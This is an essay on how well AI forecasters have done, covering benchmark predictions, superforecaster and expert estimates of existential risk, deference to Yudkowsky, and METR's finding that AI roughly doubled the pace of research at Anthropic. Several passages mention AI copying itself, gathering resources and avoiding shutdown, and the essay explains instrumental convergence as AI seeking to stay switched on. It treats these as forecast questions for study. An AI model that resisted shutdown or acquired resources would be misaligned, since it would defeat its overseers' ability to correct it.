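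Company leaders have a worse record when they name a date. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt made this testable by saying that powerful AI should be able to do, without human help, nearly all AI research and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong. He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

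That deadline hasn't arrived, but Greenblatt also derived earlier milestones by compressing *AI 2027*'s timeline to fit Anthropic's date. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and would automate their work by December. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers about twice as fast. Anthropic's employees had estimated a speedup of around four times in an April survey, though Kokotajlo suspects that they overestimate it. Progress is well behind Greenblatt's schedule if Kokotajlo's estimate is right, but it was ahead in the spring if the employees were right.

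AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. It counts one as a hit and four as misses:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
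| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI will win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Hit |

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the most harmful kind of mistake in his forecast about radiologists, because young doctors might have acted on it. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has a shortage. His forecast combined a claim about what AI could do with a claim about what would happen to the profession, and the Ledger's grade applies only to the second.

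The Ledger's total of one in five is weak evidence about bold forecasters in general. It covers the loudest predictions and grades each one as simply true or false, ignoring the probability the forecaster gave. Yudkowsky's prediction of an AI gold medal counts as a "hit", for example, but he never said it was likely. In a public disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he gave it a chance of at least 16%, while Christiano gave it less than 8%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

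If we take those two numbers at face value, Yudkowsky thought the medal was twice as likely as Christiano did. Someone who had thought the two equally good judges of AI should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which is a modest change. Both men also thought the medal was much more likely than the XPT's superforecasters did, who gave it a 2.3% chance.

### What cautious forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, and there had been none. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". People who expected extraordinary AI but little economic change by then were right about both, while those who inferred mass unemployment directly from AI's capabilities were wrong, or at least early.

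The most prominent forecast of mass unemployment does not expire until 2030. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if its trend continued. So far the panel's forecast looks more accurate.

The AI Digest forecasters overestimated how much public opinion would change in 2025, even though AI progressed faster that year than in any year before. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. Forecasters who predicted more than 5% had expected job losses and safety scares to catch the public's attention.

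The forecasters had mixed results on dangerous abilities. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% each time. Their forecast for weapons was too low mainly because they doubted that AI could give real help to people without expertise.

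The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that AI gets more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as slowly as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is an exception. Customers were paying AI companies far more than either camp expected, which suggests AI is more useful than the cautious forecasters thought. But a company can earn $65 billion a year without noticeably changing the GDP of a country whose economy is hundreds of times larger.

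### How much the record can prove

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but few of these errors are independent. When developers release a better model, its scores tend to rise on mathematics, programming and computer use together, and customers spend more on it. Epoch AI suggests that several benchmarks may measure one underlying ability. A forecaster who didn't foresee that progress would speed up after 2024 would therefore have underestimated it on nearly every question.

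On the XPT's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were four independent tests, those ratios would multiply to give evidence of about 65 to 1 that the experts understood AI better. If they were really one test asked four times, the evidence would be only about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, and probably nearer the lower one for the three benchmark questions, since the same language models were improving on all of them.

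These forecasts were also short-range, mostly looking one to four years ahead and mainly at test scores and revenue. People with very different views of the long run can agree about those. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the longer-timeline group slightly ahead by a margin that could be chance. Lifland and Erdil disagreed at the time by decades about AGI, largely because Erdil doubted how informative benchmarks are about it, so no benchmark result could have settled their disagreement. In the XPT, short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with forecasts of existential risk.

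Some of the grades come from the people who made the forecasts. Todd chose which of his predictions to discuss, and he describes his March 2025 numbers as informal, so he had to judge for himself which were on track. The AI Futures Project's figure of 70–90% depends on which measures it includes and how it averages them. Neither seems to have graded itself leniently. Todd's main conclusion is that his forecasts were too slow, and the project's is that its forecasts were too fast. But even an honest grader may not think to check the questions on which they did worst.

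Benchmark scores may also be unusually likely to exceed people's expectations. Researchers design benchmarks around what AI can't yet do, so scores start low, and companies then tune their models to do well on the popular ones. Someone who knew only this would have expected fast gains, without any special insight into AGI. That may explain some of the AI Digest group's success, since several of its members gave this reason for their high forecasts on SWE-Bench Verified, the one benchmark where the group forecast too high a score.

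The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that will favor the experts by 9 to 1, far more than any result so far except the combined benchmarks. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% divided by 91%), which will barely change the comparison between the two groups.

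## Whom should one trust on the risk of catastrophe?

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year or two, and anyone can then see who did well. Estimates of the risk that AI destroys humanity are much harder to check, because the event has not happened and nobody would be left to check them if it did.

Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and another gives it 0.12%. If no such catastrophe happens, the skeptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried forecaster 80%, so more than seventy years of evidence will favor the skeptic by only 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the worried forecaster by about 170 to 1, but nobody could use that evidence. If the worried forecaster spreads the 20% evenly over the rest of the century, ten years without a catastrophe favor the skeptic by only about 1.03 to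 1.

A single probability can also hide how much of it is guesswork. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a die. If you know that one face has a star and two don't, but can't see the other three, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Choosing one number in that range means guessing about the hidden faces. The paper argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind, so two people who estimate the risk at 0.12% and 20% may know the same facts and make different guesses about the rest.

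### Four months of argument

The organizers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, could not score forecasts for 2100, so they paid participants for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source.

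The superforecasters owed their lead in this contest to predicting the views of other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts together. People who understand other views may also judge risks better, but predicting what one's peers think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues say this lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It makes more sense if people looked for evidence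 that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions that resolve too far in the future to embarrass them.

Two of their results fit that explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Forecasters therefore probably disagree about AI risk partly because they differ on how fragile the world is in general, which may have little to do with AI.

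### A second attempt

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not argued enough, or had not understood each other. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction a chance below 1% in the XPT, and 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to give more than 10%. The concerned group were safety researchers and generalists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others. Since the Institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far typical experts disagree.

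The participants spent eight weeks on readings, an online forum and video calls. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31 hours. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity stays below a million people, or below $1 trillion of yearly output, for a million years.

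| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start: median | Start: range | End: median | End: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4%–65% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

The debate contributed little even to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention governments and the public had begun giving AI after the release of GPT-4.

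The disagreement wasn't mainly due to misunderstanding, since by the end each side could list the other's best arguments about as well as the other side could. The skeptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group argued that survival requires many things to go right, that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human goals, and that competition makes companies careless.

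One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned group has to rely on long arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why, while skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another reader agreed but thought this no excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That is a serious point against the concerned group's 20% estimate. It would be stronger if those people's records were as good on AI as on geopolitics, but the XPT superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI.

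It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds?

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would happen or not by 2030 and would change their estimates. For each one they gave the chance that it would happen and their estimate of the risk if it did. These are some of the medians:

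| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
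| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The METR question was the best one for bringing the sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Each group was more interested in different events. Progress in mathematics and economic growth, which often come up in arguments about AI risk, hardly mattered to either group.

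The skeptics could not have expected their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1% or higher, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. So a skeptic who expects to remain skeptical isn't necessarily being stubborn.

Both groups would also give great weight to news that their own peers had changed their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect trusted peers who change their minds to have learned something new. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the whole group may update too slowly.

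The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

### Do more accurate forecasters see more risk?

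If the best short-range forecasters tended to give higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk than others, people could adjust their own estimates in that direction. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a tendency using the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

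The result gives both sides a reason not to claim that good forecasters agree with them. It doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging risk, because superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate, leaving little difference in skill to compare, and only a few of the questions concerned AI. A commenter on the XPT announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the group Samotsvety, put AI risk above the average superforecaster's estimate. However, the sample was tiny, and the commenter acknowledged having higher estimates too.

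### Three kinds of expert

AI researchers know how the systems work, but many have spent little time on the arguments about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and reported that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal. The 21% seems to be the share who knew the idea at least fairly well, since 63% in the paper's breakdown had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

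The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, but it is equally possible that worried people seek out the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two. Field's sample is also small, the response rate was 10%, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

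Despite the respondents' unfamiliarity with the vocabulary, about 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks.

The University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to show less concern. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open question. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

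However, no single worry was common. In the list Responsible AI UK published, malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, while alignment and control had 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. If no answer was counted under more than one of the last three headings, about 8% of researchers were most worried about something close to what safety researchers study.

An open-ended survey question shows what comes to mind first. Only 1.2% of the researchers named security, which doesn't mean the other 98.8% think AI poses no security risk. The survey is good evidence that catastrophe doesn't dominate most AI researchers' thinking, but it can't show whether they consider it 0.1% or 10% likely.

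Safety researchers know the arguments, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Suppose 10,000 people study the argument for catastrophic AI risk and it persuades only 500. If 20% of the persuaded go to work on AI safety, and 0.2% of the rest do, the field will have 100 believers and 19 doubters. About 84% of the specialists will believe an argument that failed to persuade 95% of the people who studied it. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the argument is sound.

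The same thing can happen in the other direction. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone is less likely to take or keep a job building it, so the engineers who remain will tend to be less worried than people who understand AI equally well but left.

Recruitment may have had a large effect on the XPT experts' forecasts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. A differently recruited panel of experts might have given a median of 1% or 10% instead of 3%.

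Superforecasters started with less of a stake in the subject, and their skill is well documented on questions that resolve within about two years. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. They also cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts still beat simple extrapolation on some political questions 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than on short-range questions. Nobody has tested the accuracy of forecasts made 75 years ahead.

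The risk of AI catastrophe depends partly on politics, war and how governments react to danger, which superforecasters know well. It also depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet, and superforecasters' usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened gives little guidance about that.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Some readers defer to one person who has thought about the subject for a long time rather than to the panels. Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, and by 2022 he was writing as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that people should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has studied the question at length.

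Garfinkel's evidence was a list of bold claims:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction as its default result.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to find a few key insights and create an AI that rewrote itself and soon took over the world. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had stressed.
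- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps, including their reliance on a very sudden takeoff.

Only the first two are forecasts that clearly failed. Whether the others count as failures depends on whether one accepts Garfinkel's criticisms. He also said that he had picked examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky, and that a complete review would look better. The list is therefore a biased measure of Yudkowsky's accuracy, as a list of only his successes would be. It is better evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated person would rarely be that confident and wrong even twice.

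Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, replied that people who break new ground end up with mixed records. He argued that researchers with clean records mostly have them because they never made big claims, and that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight, perhaps 30%. Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

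The choice of weight has a large effect. Suppose everyone else's view comes to 3%, close to Garfinkel's own estimate. The table shows the averaged risk when Yudkowsky's view enters at 99%, or at 50% to correct for overconfidence:

| Weight on Yudkowsky's view | Entered at 99% | Entered at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 13% | 8% |
| 30% | 32% | 17% |

If Yudkowsky's estimate gets more than a few percent of the weight, the result depends more on how much one trusts him than on what everyone else believes. Ngo would probably dislike this use of his numbers, because he thinks people should defer to a person's whole worldview rather than to single probabilities. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that single probabilities can decide what to fund. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic keeps more than half its value if AI doom is less than 50% likely, but matters in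 only one future out of 10,000 if doom is 99.99% likely. Ngo replied that a funder who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also adopt his view that money can do little about it.

Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. His narrower point still holds after the replies, since even Ngo and Shah thought nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities as they stand.

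### Does being right about speed count?

Yudkowsky has had one notable success since then. He had given about twice the probability that Paul Christiano did to an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If that result doubled the odds on his whole worldview, a reader who had given it 10% weight would now give it 18%, and the averaged risk in the table's middle row would rise from 13% to about 20%. But the medal tested how fast AI would improve, not whether it would turn against people or whether they could stop it.

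Rosenberg and colleagues found four main disagreements behind the two groups' estimates, and a good record on AI progress bears on them unequally:

| What the groups disagreed about | Does a good record on AI progress help? |
|---|---|
| How soon AI will far surpass humans at everything | Yes, though the record covers only a few years |
| How often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction | Very little |
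| Whether killing everyone would stay hard for advanced AI | Very little |
| How well society will respond | Partly, since faster progress leaves less time |

The people who forecast benchmarks well have a weaker record of forecasting society's response to AI. The AI Digest group, for example, expected public concern to grow much more in 2025 than it did.

After the XPT, the Institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Their answers show how much of the disagreement is about timing:

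| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row covers only the people who answered this later survey, so it differs from the tournament's medians. The later question also defined extinction less carefully.) The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples if they assume that AGI comes by 2070. Similarly, LEAP's median expert sees five times as much risk by 2100 under rapid progress as under slow progress. But even assuming AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate is six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with nine times without that assumption.

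A reader who trusts the experts on timing and the superforecasters on everything else would therefore put the risk of catastrophe near 1%, if AGI by 2070 now looks nearly certain. A reader who trusts the experts on everything would put it near 6%. The record of AI forecasts so far supports moving from 0.225% toward 1%, but gives much less reason to move from 1% to 6%.

The 2023 skeptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave twice as high a probability as the concerned group that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030. If the proofs that AI produced in 2026 meet that question's terms, the result favors the skeptics as forecasters by 2 to 1. A reader who used it to decide whom to trust on extinction would move toward the skeptics, which the concerned group would consider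 a mistake.

Questions about dangerous behavior are a better test of who understands the risk. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and the skeptics gave 1%. Such a finding would favor the concerned group by 25 to 1, while no finding by then would favor the skeptics by about 1.3 to 1. By the skeptics' own forecasts, a positive finding would raise their median estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

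## What justifies a shorter or longer AI timeline than the consensus?

Estimates of AI risk depend partly on when advanced AI arrives. Researchers who expect it earlier than the LEAP panel does tend to claim that the panel's forecast is old, that they have seen evidence the panel lacked, or that expert panels always underestimate AI progress. Those who expect it later mostly argue that AI does far better on tests than at work. Researchers can put rough numbers on most of these claims, and the numbers often justify a smaller departure from the consensus than the claims suggest.

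### How much does an old survey matter?

People still cite AI researchers' forecast of an even chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, but AI Impacts collected those answers in October 2023. AI has since reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and solved a Millennium Prize Problem, so the same researchers would probably give a different date today. LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, before the Millennium Prize solution and METR's November report.

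An old forecast needs updating even if nothing surprising has happened. The ESPAI researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without such machines, that first 10% is ruled out, and the new 50% date is the one that originally had 55%, probably a few years after 2047. Surprising progress would move the date earlier.

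A researcher can estimate how much the news should change a timeline by looking at people who forecast both before and after it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates that Lifland and Kokotajlo have given for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2023, Kokotajlo's date was 2027, and in January 2024, Lifland's was 2038. By April 2026, after the changes in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's was about mid-2029 and Lifland's about mid-2033. More than two years of news had moved Lifland's date four or five years earlier and Kokotajlo's about two years later.

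Those moves are small compared with the gaps between surveys, but people who already expected fast progress had less to be surprised by. ESPAI's date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The survey's respondents would probably now give a date earlier than 2047, though nobody knows how much earlier.

The age of the forecasts explains very little of the gap between safety researchers and LEAP. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel's median year was 2050, while Kokotajlo's was already 2029. The safety leaders had given 2033 in February, before the panel answered. Both forecasts were about twenty years earlier than the panel's, with access to the same news.

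### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

New evidence is a better reason to depart if it would have changed the panel's forecast. The strongest recent candidate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

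METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The figure depends on the method:

| How METR estimated the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2x; neither 1.3x nor 3x would be surprising |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| The same data, analyzed in other ways | 1.1–2.9x |
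| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause it.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader therefore learns mainly that a competent group saw the data and reached this conclusion.

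There are reasons to trust METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic other than free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access in the future for criticizing the redactions. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

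The redacted data probably contained something new. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic's staff knew about the speed-up months before the public did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

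But some of the news was public before November. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz had already taken such statements seriously, so he changed his forecast only slightly and thought that people making large changes should have made them earlier. A researcher should count only evidence that the experts haven't already used, so METR's report justifies a larger move away from LEAP's spring forecast than from the forecast of someone who had read everything Anthropic published by October.

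### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November 10, everyone who worked on the project's update thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

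They had not seen it coming. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so fast a pace by November at under 4%. A result that a model considers this unlikely means that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose someone had fully believed the 4%, which is odds of 1 to 24. How far they should now believe in the speed-up depends on how easily METR could have reported it by mistake:

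| How much likelier METR's finding is if the speed-up is real | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 11% |
| 10 times | 29% |
| 24 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 81% |

Nobody should believe a model that completely, and a little doubt about it makes a surprising finding much easier to accept. Suppose the same person had kept a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and had given a fast pace even odds in that case. Their starting probability of a fast pace would have been 8.6% instead of 4%, and a finding 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not would raise it to 69%.

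Lifland and colleagues instead threw out the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's data on automated tasks gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

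Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so the closeness of their dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7x also treats an uncertain estimate as a known fact. If the true overall speed-up is 1.3x, which wouldn't surprise METR, then AI's 80% share comes to about 1.2x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, so it would not be surprising.

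METR's report moved Kokotajlo's date by a year or two, but he and the LEAP panel are more than twenty years apart, so most of that gap comes from what he believed before the report. The report could still substantially move someone who starts from the panel's answers, which imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If METR's finding is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, the chance rises to 43%, or to 30% if the panel had already counted half of the evidence. Both estimates still imply much later AGI than the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance before 2028.

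### Is the estimate believable?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Training compute isn't growing faster than before, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If research labor and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and experimental compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now make researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported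 a speedup of about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. He objects, among other things, that experimental compute has probably grown faster than usual, since a company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more of it. He calculates that doubling this compute relative to trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no help from AI.

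Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

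If both of his corrections are right and the effects multiply, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR found the same speedup when it included every developer's models, but this is well short of the doubling at Anthropic. The OpenAI survey may understate the effect of AI, because its respondents compared the newest model with an older one, not with having no AI. They also work for a different company. METR may have had good evidence on experimental compute, but readers can't tell, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate.

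### Correcting a panel that always errs the same way

Nearly every group has underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, so a researcher might adjust a panel's next forecast before using it. Suppose a panel expected a milestone in 36 months, it arrived in 12, and the same panel now puts AGI 24 years away, as LEAP's experts did in 2026 when they forecast 2050.

A proportional correction divides the predicted wait by three, which gives 8 years, or 2034. A fixed correction subtracts the 24 months by which the panel's forecast was too late, which gives 22 years, or 2048. The proportional correction is right if the panel underestimated how fast AI improves and will keep underestimating it by the same factor. The fixed correction is right if AI was two years further along than the panel knew and has since improved at the speed the panel expected.

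LEAP's forecast of AI's time horizon supports the fixed correction, because the panel had partly underestimated what AI could already do. METR's November estimate supports the proportional one, though with a smaller factor. If progress stayed twice as fast as the panel assumed, the 24 years to AGI would become 12, and it would come around 2038. But this assumes that a speed-up METR measured over one year, at one company and on well-specified tasks, will last for more than a decade.

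One surprise is also a small sample, so a researcher should apply only part of either correction. The table measures the share of the proportional correction on a log scale, so applying half of it divides the wait by the square root of three:

| Share of the correction | Proportional: years until AGI | Fixed: years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 |
| A quarter | 18.2 | 23.5 |
| Half | 13.9 | 23 |
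| All | 8 | 22 |

The choice between the two kinds of correction matters more than the share, and it depends on why the panel was wrong.

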